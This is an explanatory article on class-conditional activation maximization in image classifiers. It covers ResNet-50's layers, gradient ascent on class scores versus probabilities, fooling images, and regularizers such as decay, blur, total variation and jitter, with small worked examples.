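# Class-conditional activation maximization: images made for one output class, and why they are a poor guide to a network's intermediate layers

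## Background: class scores, hidden layers and images made by gradient ascent

Class-conditional activation maximization is a technique for studying image classifiers, which are programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. A researcher picks a class, such as "goldfish", and starts from random noise or a blank image. An optimization procedure then alters the pixels in small steps until the classifier gives "goldfish" a high score. The result is a class image, a synthetic and often strange picture made of patterns that raise the goldfish score. The technique is one form of activation maximization, which searches for an input that makes a chosen quantity in a network as large as possible. That quantity can be a class score or the activity of a single unit deep inside the network. Many papers call the whole family of techniques feature visualization.

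Most of the literature and its vocabulary developed from work on convolutional neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Following one photograph through such a network is the easiest way to learn that vocabulary.

### One photograph through ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is a convenient example. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) presented it as one of several networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. It is an old network, but researchers still study it and its variants. According to the *resnet50* reference page for PyTorch, a software library that distributes trained copies of the network, a program resizes each photograph, crops it to the central 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the colour values before the network receives it. With three colour values per pixel, the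 network's input is 150,528 numbers.

The first layer has 64 filters. Each filter is a block of 147 weights, covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the colour value under it, and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter two pixels and repeats this until it has covered the image, which produces a grid of 112 by 112 sums. After a normalization step, a function called a ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Each number in the resulting grid is the activation of one unit, and all the units that share a filter form a channel. A channel is therefore a kind of map of where one pattern appears in the photograph and how strongly.

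Later layers repeat the operation on the channels of the layer before, so their filters respond to combinations of simpler patterns. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks of three convolutions each, and every block adds its own input back onto its output, which is the "residual" device that made such deep networks easier to train. On the way up the grids shrink and the channels multiply:

| Stage | Grid of positions | Channels | Numbers in all |
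|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 colours | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Penultimate layer | 1 × 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Class scores | – | – | 1,000 |

The step from 7 × 7 to 1 × 1 is a plain average: the network takes the 49 values of each channel and keeps only their mean. This leaves 2,048 numbers, the penultimate layer, which record how active each channel was but no longer where. (Usage varies. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply the word "penultimate" to the class scores themselves, because the softmax comes after them. Here it always means the last hidden layer.)

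The class scores, or logits, follow from the penultimate layer by simple arithmetic. For class $c$,

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{c,k}\,h_k ,$$

where $h_k$ is the average activation of channel $k$, $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that connects it to the class, and $b_c$ is a constant. No $h_k$ can be negative, so a positive weight makes the channel count in favour of the class and a negative weight makes it count against. The network proper ends here: in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* the last operation returns the 1,000 scores and nothing else. A separate function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

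$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} .$$

A class's probability depends on the scores of all the classes. If goldfish scores 12 and tench scores 10, with every other class far below, goldfish has a probability of about 88%. The probability would be the same if goldfish scored 2 and tench scored 0, with the rest still far below.

The layers between the pixels and the class scores are called hidden, or intermediate, layers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus made an early survey of what these layers respond to, using an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. For each channel, they took the photographs that activated it most and projected the activation back down to the pixels. The second layer responded to corners and edges between colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole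 objects in varied poses. The image patches that most activated one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the projection showed that the channel responded to grass in the background. The network developed channels for mesh and grass even though it was trained only to predict object labels.

### Changing the weights, changing the image

Training sets the network's weights, about 25.6 million of them in ResNet-50. A program feeds in a batch of photographs with known labels and computes a loss $L$, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. Back-propagation then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and the program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

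$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. He and colleagues used batches of 256 photographs and up to 600,000 steps, or roughly 120 passes through the training set. Each step changes the weights but not the labelled photographs.

Activation maximization runs the same machinery with the roles swapped. The weights stay where training left them, and back-propagation carries on down to the pixels to find how a small change in each one would alter the chosen activation $a(x)$. The program then changes the image $x$:

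$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x} .$$

The plus sign makes this gradient ascent, so each step changes the image in the direction that increases the activation. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes stopping either when the activation passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi allow 1,000 steps per image. The process leads to a local maximum, and a higher one may exist elsewhere.

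Training has to find weights that work for more than a million photographs at once, whereas gradient ascent on a class image adjusts 150,528 values to raise a single class score. Nothing in the basic procedure keeps the image close to what a camera could record. The result is usually high-frequency noise that gets a very high score but contains no recognizable object. Nguyen and colleagues show an example, a "bell pepper" image in which no person would find a pepper.

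The image also depends on the network's weights. PyTorch distributes two sets of weights for the same architecture, ResNet-50. One classifies 76.1% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, and the other 80.9%. A goldfish image made with one set is evidence about that set, but any conclusion drawn from it about the other is a guess.

### From hidden units to ImageNet classes

Activation maximization is modeled on work in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such a picture the cell's preferred stimulus. The computation also predates modern deep learning. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, credit Williams, and independently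 Linden and Kindermann, with an algorithm that holds a trained network's weights fixed, sends the output error back to the input layer and adjusts the input until the network produces a desired output.

The name "activation maximization" comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, and their targets were hidden units. They worked with two kinds of network, deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders, which learn to model or rebuild their inputs without any class labels. The data were small: handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and patches of natural images measuring 12 by 12. One could search the data for the inputs that excite a unit most, but then one has to decide how many to keep, what they have in common and which part of each is responsible. Erhan and colleagues solved for an input instead:

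$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x),$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, measured before the unit's nonlinearity. The condition $\|x\|=\rho$ fixes the overall intensity of the input, since otherwise the procedure could often win just by turning up the contrast. For a unit in the first layer the answer needs no search at all. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, and the best input of a given intensity has the same pattern as the weights. From the second layer on, no such shortcut exists.

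They ran the ascent from nine random starting points per unit and were surprised to find that most runs arrived at roughly the same picture. They also fed each finished picture back in, checked the other units, and found that the pictures were mostly specific to the units they were made for. Some third-layer units of the digit networks yielded pseudo-digits, and units trained on natural patches yielded gratings and corners. The results tended to look more like parts of images than whole training examples, which the team thought might more accurately show what a single unit does. But with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs stopped converging on one answer, and the team suspected that the method had worked so well only because the data were simple.

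A network trained without labels poses another difficulty, because one must first find out which unit to look at. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network of a billion connections on frames from 10 million YouTube videos and wanted to know whether it had developed a face detector. They measured how well every neuron distinguished faces from other images on a separate test set of 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "not a face". They had to identify this neuron before they could compute its optimal stimulus, which looked like a face.

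Training a classifier ties each output to one label, so anyone who wants a picture of "goldfish" knows which output to maximize. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximized the class scores of a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, with a penalty on intense pixels. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply the method of Erhan and colleagues to an ImageNet classifier.

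### Class images and saliency maps

The same paper introduced a second technique which is easy to confuse with the class image, because it uses the same derivative. A saliency map starts from a given photograph $I_0$ and a class $c$, and asks how sensitive the class score is to each pixel of that photograph:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I=I_0} .$$

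A bright spot in the map marks a pixel where a small change would shift the score a lot. Computing the map takes a single backward pass and leaves the photograph $I_0$ unchanged. If activation maximization started from $I_0$ instead of noise, its first step would follow the gradient whose size the map shows. A class image is the result of many such steps from a starting image with no object in it, and Simonyan and colleagues describe it as "not specific to any particular image".

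This difference affects how one can check the results. A saliency map marks places in a real photograph, and anyone can see whether the object is there. Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into boxes around objects and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained specifically for localization. That is a respectable result for a network trained without boxes. A class image has no corresponding photograph, so judging it requires other evidence.

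Later papers made the same distinction in different terms. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reserves "feature visualization" for generated examples and uses "attribution" for methods that find which part of an existing example is responsible for a network's activation. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) puts class images under "input reconstruction", separate from methods that cover parts of an image or trace an activation back to its pixels.

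### Evidence for a class, and what a layer responds to

A class score is only one possible target. *Feature Visualization*, which describes class scores as "the evidence for each class", also lists a unit at one position, a channel across all positions and a whole layer, among others. The choice of target determines what the image can show about the network.

A network's hidden layers can detect things that are not among its output classes. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that displays every channel of an ImageNet classifier as a small grey picture, updated live from a webcam. Channel 151 of the fifth convolutional layer, a 13 by 13 grid of activations, responded to the faces of humans, a cat and lions, despite changes in size, pose and lighting. ImageNet has no "face" class, so the network presumably learned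 to detect faces because they help it distinguish among the classes ImageNet does have. When a person sat in front of the camera with no ImageNet object in view, the class probabilities fluctuated with the camera's noise, while fifth-layer detectors for faces, shoulders and text remained steady.

There is no "face" output to maximize here, and hidden channels have no labels, which remains a practical handicap. Zhu and Cangelosi observed in 2025 that most earlier work had focused on output neurons and overlooked the intermediate layers. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points to a reason why the newest tools do not automatically work as well for those layers. Several of them steer an image generator with a text prompt. A class label can readily serve as the prompt, but describing a hidden unit in words loses information, sometimes so much that the method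 fails.

Two questions should be kept separate: which patterns in an image raise the score for a class such as goldfish, and what a given hidden layer responds to, whichever classes its channels serve. A class image bears directly on the first question. It is much less clear that it provides evidence about channel 151, because optimizing only a class score can ignore any hidden channel that does not help to raise that score.

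## How an image is optimized for one class

Simonyan and colleagues made their class images by searching for the image $x$ that solves

$$\arg\max_x \; S_c(x) - \lambda\,\|x\|^2 .$$

Here $S_c(x)$ is the class score, $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on that sum. Doubling a pixel's value quadruples its penalty, so strong colours remain only where they raise the score a lot. Later methods also penalize other properties, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

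Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the mean training photograph from every input during training, so a pixel value of zero in this formula means "as bright as the average photograph at this spot" and a negative value means darker. Their network had five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and its top prediction was wrong for 39.7% of the ImageNet validation photographs. That error rate was respectable in 2013, but it is about twice that of the better ResNet-50 weights.

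### The loop

1. Start with the zero image, which stands for the average training photograph.
2. Run the network forwards and read off $S_c$.
3. Back-propagate from that one output to the pixels, leaving the weights alone. This gives $\partial S_c/\partial x$, one number per pixel and colour.
4. Update the image: $x \leftarrow (1-2\eta\lambda)\,x + \eta\,\partial S_c/\partial x$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
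5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
6. Add the mean training photograph back, so that the result has ordinary colours and can go on a page.

The bracket in step 4 comes from differentiating the penalty. Each update moves the whole image slightly towards the average photograph, then adds a small change that raises the score. Other versions of the loop differ mainly in the starting image. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) starts with random pixel values instead of zeros.

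The 2013 paper gives no values for $\lambda$, the step size or the number of steps, and the survey by Nguyen and colleagues notes that people choose the step size by trial. The loop usually ends while the image is still changing. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps for most of its images and reports that the results seemed to keep improving as the number of steps increased exponentially.

Some researchers run this optimization only for the final score and discard the image. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) does this for federated learning, in which several participants train a model together without pooling their data. The method starts from a random image and maximizes one class score for a fixed number of steps. It uses the final score as a rough estimate of how much the model learned about that class from a participant's data,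 on the assumption that a model trained on few examples of a class cannot reach a high score for it.

### A classifier with two pixels

The whole calculation fits on a few lines if the classifier has only two pixels and no hidden layers. Let $S = w\cdot x$ with $w = (3, -4)$, so that a bright first pixel and a dark second pixel raise the score. The gradient of the objective is $w - 2\lambda x$, and it is zero at

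$$x^* = \frac{w}{2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the class image is $(3, -4)$. Its score is $3\cdot 3 + (-4)\cdot(-4) = 25$, and the penalty subtracts 12.5. Starting from $(0, 0)$ with a step size of 0.5, the loop moves to $(1.5, -2)$, then $(2.25, -3)$, then $(2.625, -3.5)$. The scores at these points are 12.5, 18.75 and 21.875, and each step halves the remaining distance to the class image. Any other starting point would lead to the same image, but a step size above 2 would overshoot by more each time and never converge.

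As with the first-layer units of Erhan and colleagues, the class image of a linear classifier is its weights drawn as a picture, often called the classifier's template. Changing $\lambda$ changes only the contrast. At $\lambda = 0.25$ the image is $(6, -8)$, the same pattern at double the intensity. At $\lambda = 0$ there is no best image, because the score can increase without limit.

The class image shows everything that affects this classifier's score, an ideal that deep networks don't meet.

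### What hidden layers change

A deep network also has a template, but only a local one. Simonyan and colleagues approximate the score near any image $I_0$ as $w\cdot I + b$, where $w$ is the derivative of the score at $I_0$. Step 3 of the loop computes this $w$. The update then changes the image, some ReLUs switch on and others off, and the next backward pass produces a different $w$. The finished image is the result of a long series of templates, each valid only near the image it was computed from.

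One consequence is that the ascent can end in the wrong place. Suppose a class comes in two forms, and the score is whichever of two detectors responds more strongly:

$$S(x) = \max(3x_1,\; 4x_2).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ again, the two local maxima are the image $(3, 0)$, with a score of 9, and the image $(0, 4)$, with a score of 16. If the ascent starts at $(1, 0.5)$, the first detector outputs 3 and the second outputs 2, so only $x_1$ receives any gradient from the class score. The penalty shrinks $x_2$ to zero, and the loop settles at $(3, 0)$, an image with no trace of the second detector's feature. No sequence of small uphill steps leads from there to the higher-scoring image at $(0, 4)$.

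Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, showed the same dependence on the starting image in an ImageNet classifier. They sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters by the network's penultimate-layer activations. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre and started the ascent from that blurry average. With the weights and the target class "grocery store" unchanged, one starting image led to rows of produce, another to a scene with a cashier, and another to a storefront seen from the car park.

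Images optimized from random starts vary much less. Erhan and colleagues found that theirs mostly converged on one picture, and Nguyen, Clune and colleagues found the same in a larger network in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), even when they searched through a trained image generator. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), however, describes the results as heavily dependent on the initial image. These reports are probably compatible. An average of 15 storefronts looks more like a storefront than like a crate of apples. Two noise images differ at every pixel, but neither resembles a storefront more than a crate of apples. If so, getting the same picture from nine random starts is weak evidence that the class has only one form.

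### Class score or probability

The optimization so far has used the class score rather than the probability, which is the number people usually read off a classifier. Simonyan and colleagues avoided the probability because it can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the optimization to concentrate on the chosen class. Qin and colleagues repeat this reasoning as standard advice.

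The derivative makes the argument precise. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives $\log P_c = S_c - \log\sum_k e^{S_k}$, and therefore

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k = (1-P_c)\,\nabla S_c - \sum_{k\neq c} P_k \nabla S_k .$$

The probabilities of the other classes add up to $1-P_c$, which is also the weight on the target class. Lowering their scores therefore always counts as much in total as raising the target's score, and the most probable of these classes count most.

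If there are only two classes, and the target's score is 2 and its rival's is 5, then $P_c = 1/(1+e^{3}) \approx 0.047$, and the gradient of $\log P_c$ is $0.953\,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_{\text{rival}})$. Raising the target's score to 3 increases its probability to about 0.12. Lowering the rival's score to 4 has the same effect, although the image may contain no more of the target class than before.

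In the two-pixel classifier, this can remove part of the image. If a rival class has weights $(3, 0)$, a bright first pixel supports both classes equally. The gradient of $\log P_c$ then points along $(3,-4) - (3,0) = (0,-4)$, so the first pixel stays at zero. With the same penalty, the ascent stops at about $(0, -0.49)$, whereas the score-based class image was $(3, -4)$. Anyone who looked only at the probability-based image would conclude that the first pixel has nothing to do with the class.

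That version is also very faint, and the reason is a separate one. The gradient of the probability itself carries an extra factor, $\nabla P_c = P_c\,\nabla\log P_c$, so it shrinks at both ends of the scale. For two classes, the sizes compare as follows:

| Target of the ascent | What the factor multiplies | Rival ahead by 10 | Rival ahead by 3 | Level | Target ahead by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
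| Score $S_c$ | $\nabla S_c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\log P_c$ | $\nabla S_c - \nabla S_{\text{rival}}$ | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.0067 |
| $P_c$ | $\nabla S_c - \nabla S_{\text{rival}}$ | 0.000045 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.0066 |

Gradient ascent on $P_c$ barely changes the image when $P_c$ is near 0, which is common when the image is noise and there are 1,000 classes. Ascending $\log P_c$ instead fixes this. When $P_c$ is near 1, both gradients shrink toward zero, and even a weak penalty is enough to stop the ascent.

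### Why probability images looked worse

Simonyan and colleagues also tried optimizing the probability. They report in a single sentence that the results "were not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of their reasoning about rival classes. They show no such images and give no measurements.

*Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from scores, but explains them less confidently. Besides the usual explanation, it suggests that optimizing through the softmax may be harder. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* similarly attributes the problem more to a badly behaved gradient, like the one in the bottom row of the table, than to the inclusion of other classes. If the gradient were the only cause, switching to the logarithm should solve most of the problem. The evidence is mixed. *Feature Visualization* describes a reformulation borrowed from work on adversarial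 examples, which is equivalent to optimizing the softmax but usually easier to handle, and reports that it seemed no better than raw probabilities. In *Plug & Play*, $\log P_c$ worked well.

The images in *Plug & Play*, unlike those in *Feature Visualization*, came from a trained generator, which mostly draws realistic pictures. *Feature Visualization* notes that very strong regularization with a generative model fixes the trouble with optimizing probabilities. This fits the explanation about rival classes fairly well, because a search that can change every pixel freely has far more ways to make an impala less likely without drawing a hartebeest than a search restricted to plausible photographs. Still, these are informal impressions of image quality, and they do not settle which explanation is right.

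*Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) compares the two objectives on a related task, recovering what the private training images of a class looked like. The classes were people in a face-recognition system, and the attacks searched an image generator's outputs for a face with a high $\log P_c$. The team replaced $\log P_c$ with the class score and used a second classifier, trained on the same private faces, to check whether each reconstruction showed the right person. The success rate rose from 80.5% to 92.5% for one attack and from 30.6% to 78.5% for an older, weaker one. Like Simonyan and colleagues, they explain that an image can be easy to tell apart from images of other people without being close to the person's real photographs. But the new objective also included a penalty that kept the penultimate activations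 near typical values, so the gain did not come only from switching to the class score.

Other comparisons found smaller or less consistent differences. In *MIBench* (2024), a benchmark for such attacks, the score gave the best results when the attack used several networks at once, but a different loss did best with a single network. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) used the two gradients to turn training images into artificial outliers and found that the score's gradient worked only slightly better. Together, these comparisons make the score a sensible default, though its advantage depends on the rest of the set-up.

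### A weakness of the score

A valid objection to using scores is that adding the same quantity to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity varies from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that one can therefore change the gradient of a class score arbitrarily without changing any prediction.

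In the two-pixel classifier, adding $10x_1$ to both scores changes the weights to $(13,-4)$ for the target and $(13,0)$ for the rival. The probabilities stay the same for every image, and so does the class image based on $\log P_c$. But the class image based on the score changes from $(3,-4)$ to $(13,-4)$, so the first pixel now dominates it. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the equivalent problem for heatmaps, which mark the parts of a photograph that matter for a class. Altering an ImageNet network without changing its probabilities badly distorted the heatmaps based on scores, but not those based on probabilities.

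That network was built to make the point, and ordinary training may never produce anything so extreme. But Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, think two training runs could end with the same probabilities and very different score gradients. They generally recommend using probabilities for heatmaps, except with methods that suffer from fading gradients, a problem that plain gradient ascent on a class image also has.

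Class images are surprisingly recognizable, given how loosely scores are tied to predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a trained network's scores happen to behave like a rough model of what each class looks like, with $S_c(x)$ representing the log-probability of image $x$ within class $c$. If so, maximizing the score finds the most typical image of the class under this implicit model. They add that such images may then be of limited use for explaining how the network tells classes apart.

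*Plug & Play Generative Networks* also starts from probability theory, but arrives at $\log P_c(x)$ as the target instead of the score. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given a class is proportional to $p(x)\,P_c(x)$, where $p(x)$ measures how plausible the image is in general. Taking logarithms gives $\log p(x) + \log P_c(x)$. The squared-norm penalty of Simonyan and colleagues is then a crude version of the first term, since it treats pixel values as draws from a bell curve around the average photograph. In this framework, the score is only a substitute for the second term. The disagreement is about whether the score already contains a usable model of what images look like or whether that model has to come from somewhere else.

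### When contrast is the point

For some questions, the influence of rival classes is useful. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives the example of "hartebeest" and "impala", two similar antelopes that are both ImageNet classes. An image that maximizes the "hartebeest" score is likely to excite "impala" strongly too, and it may not show what is distinctive about a hartebeest. The network even labelled some of the grocery-store images "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store". To see what separates the two antelopes, one can maximize $\log P_c$, or directly maximize one score while minimizing the other.

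*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases this kind of question as "Why P, rather than Q?" For photographs, there is good evidence that the two questions have different answers. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025), Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge used nine ImageNet networks to repeat a 2022 experiment by Wang and Wang. They altered real photographs along different gradients, changing no pixel by more than 0.3% of its range. Changes along the gradient of the correct class's score raised that score, while changes along the contrastive gradient, which points in the same direction as the gradient of the probability, raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy. So a change that increases the evidence for a class may not make the network choose that class.

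*Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) uses a compromise that avoids the fading gradient. It drops the softmax and maximizes the margin between the target's score and the highest rival score. The gradient that raises the target's score then stays at full strength however far ahead the target is, and the objective still includes the strongest rival.

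*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) pairs two classifiers, assigns each a different target class, and uses an image generator to search for one picture that each classifier assigns to its own target with high probability. The selection rule also requires each classifier to give its own target a higher probability than the other classifier's target. Otherwise, a classifier could score both classes highly, and the picture would not show a disagreement.

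## Constraints on the image: penalties, random transformations and Fourier coding

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) measured how confidently a classifier can label "fooling images", the unrecognizable pictures that an unconstrained search produces. Their classifier was a copy of AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet network whose top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs. They tried three kinds of search, all maximizing the class's probability rather than its score.

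Two of the searches used evolutionary algorithms. Each kept the best image so far for each of the 1,000 classes, picked one at random and altered it slightly. The altered copy then replaced the stored image of any class for which the network gave the copy a higher probability. One version altered individual pixels, while the other altered a separate small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The third search used gradient ascent, starting from the average photograph plus a little noise.

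| Search | Length | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution of single pixels | 20,000 generations | median 21.59%; at least 99% for 45 classes |
| Evolution of regular patterns | 5,000 generations | median 88.11% |
| Gradient ascent | until the target reached 99.99% | 99.99% |

The network is no more confident about real photographs. According to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), its median confidence in its top label was 60.3% across the 50,000 validation photographs and 86.7% across those it classified correctly.

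The evolved images contained features associated with their target classes, such as the blue of water and the orange of a starfish in the "starfish" image, and red stitching on white in the "baseball" image. Many repeated one motif, and deleting some of the copies usually lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the high confidence to how classifiers are trained. A classifier has to separate the classes, so it divides up the whole space of possible images, and the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish. An image deep inside that region gets a high probability even if it barely resembles a photograph.

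Retraining on fooling images gave limited protection. Adding 9,000 of them to the training set as a 1,001st class lowered the median confidence that evolution could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same kind of pattern generator into the new class, so it had partly learned to recognize the generator's output. With a classifier of handwritten digits, evolution still produced fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining.

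### Why fine patterns raise a score so easily

Images from unconstrained gradient ascent consist mostly of high frequencies, meaning patterns that change from one pixel to the next. One reason is the number of pixels. Near any given image, the class score is roughly a weighted sum of 150,528 colour values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the change is invisible but the score rises by about 15. That is far more than the gap of two points that gave goldfish an 88% probability over tench. Where neighbouring pixels move in different directions, many such changes add up to a pattern that looks like static.

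*Feature Visualization* traces part of the noise to layers that skip positions, such as the first layer of ResNet-50, which moves its 7-pixel-wide filter two pixels at a time. Pixels along a row then alternate between falling under four placements of the filter and three. In two dimensions, each pixel falls under 16, 12 or 9 placements. Back-propagation adds up one term per placement, so the gradient contains a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the class.

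Yosinski and colleagues tentatively propose another cause. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90 on real photographs, compared with 5.4 for the five for the finest patterns. For both groups to influence a second-layer unit equally, the connections from the fine filters must be about 17 times as strong. Back-propagation multiplies the gradient by those same connection strengths, so it amplifies changes to fine patterns more than changes to coarse ones.

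### Decay, blur and clipping

A penalty, like the squared norm of Simonyan and colleagues, changes the objective. Yosinski and colleagues instead correct the image after every step:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $a$ is the activation or class score and $r$ is an operation that makes the image slightly more regular. This is a more general scheme, since $r$ need not correspond to the gradient of any penalty. They used four operations.

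| Operation $r$ | Artefact it removes | Bias it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Decay: multiply the image by $1-\theta$ | a few extreme pixel values that dominate the picture | low contrast, close to the average photograph |
| Blur: mix each pixel with its neighbours | high-frequency patterns | soft edges, including edges the network responds to |
| Clip by size: set the faintest pixels to zero | weak patterns all over the background | an isolated object on a blank ground |
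| Clip by contribution: set the least useful pixels to zero | the same weak patterns | sparse outlines, with little context |

Decay is nearly the same as the squared-norm penalty. Blurring takes more computation, so the team did it only every few steps, with a wider blur. The clipping operations address a problem that remains after decay and blurring. Almost every pixel has some gradient, so even the corners of the image fill with patterns that raise the score only slightly.

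Measuring a pixel's contribution exactly means setting it to zero and running the network again, which takes 51,529 runs per step for an image of 227 by 227 pixels. The team approximated the contribution by $\left|\sum_c x_c\,\partial a/\partial x_c\right|$, summed over the pixel's three colours, which needs only the gradient already computed for the ascent.

Any of these operations can spoil the result if it is too strong, and they interact. Yosinski and colleagues therefore generated images with 300 random combinations of settings and chose by eye four combinations that complemented one another. For the class "gorilla", the setting with strong decay and no blur gave high-frequency patterns. The team's favorite, with a wide blur and almost no decay, gave smooth, low-frequency shapes. A third, which blanked the faintest half of the pixels at each step, left a few important regions. The network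 and the target class were the same each time, so the differences in style came from the settings, which is a good reason to look at all four images together, as the team recommends.

### Total variation and jitter

Blurring softens every edge. Total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, allows more control over which edges survive. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, use the form

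$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{u,v} \Big[(x_{v,u+1}-x_{v,u})^2 + (x_{v+1,u}-x_{v,u})^2\Big]^{\beta/2},$$

summed over the colours and scaled by constants. The exponent $\beta$ decides what happens to edges. Consider a row of pixels that rises from 0 to 10. With $\beta = 1$, a single jump of 10 costs 10, and so does a ramp of ten steps of 1. With $\beta = 2$, the jump costs 100 and the ramp still costs 10, so the optimization prefers ramps and the image looks blurred. The standard choice, $\beta = 1$, keeps edges but left isolated bright spikes in their images, because a sharp change around a very small spot adds little to the total. Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on $\beta = 2$ and accepted some blur.

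Mahendran and Vedaldi also limited the brightness of each pixel, for the same reason that Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall intensity of the input. The pixel penalty grows with the sixth power of intensity, so doubling a pixel's intensity multiplies its penalty by 64. A hard cap also limits intensity to twice the typical value, but with the cap alone, pixels tended to saturate.

Their last constraint, jitter, came from a 2015 Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka. Before each step, the program shifts the image by a random number of pixels, and the ascent then maximizes the average score over shifts:

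$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[S_c(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x),$$

where $\tau$ is a random shift. A pattern that works only when it lines up with the network's grid gains little from this. If a fine stripe pattern raises the score by 5 in one position and lowers it by 5 when it moves over by a pixel, its average effect is zero. In an image for AlexNet's "tree frog" class, jitter produced larger and crisper structures.

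Jitter can also hide a pattern that the classifier depends on. The two-pixel classifier from the previous section has weights $(3,-4)$, and its class image is also $(3,-4)$. If the random transformation swaps the two pixels half of the time, the average weights and the class image both become $(-0.5,-0.5)$, which removes the contrast between a bright first pixel and a dark second one. An ImageNet classifier usually tolerates small shifts of an object, so jitter presumably hides much less in its class images.

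Thirteen people with no background in this work compared images made with no, weak or strong regularization and chose the one "whose content is more easily understood". They preferred at least some regularization for every layer tested, and strong regularization for the deepest ones. The images were photographs reconstructed from a layer's activations rather than class images, and the study measured how legible they were, not how faithful they were to the network.

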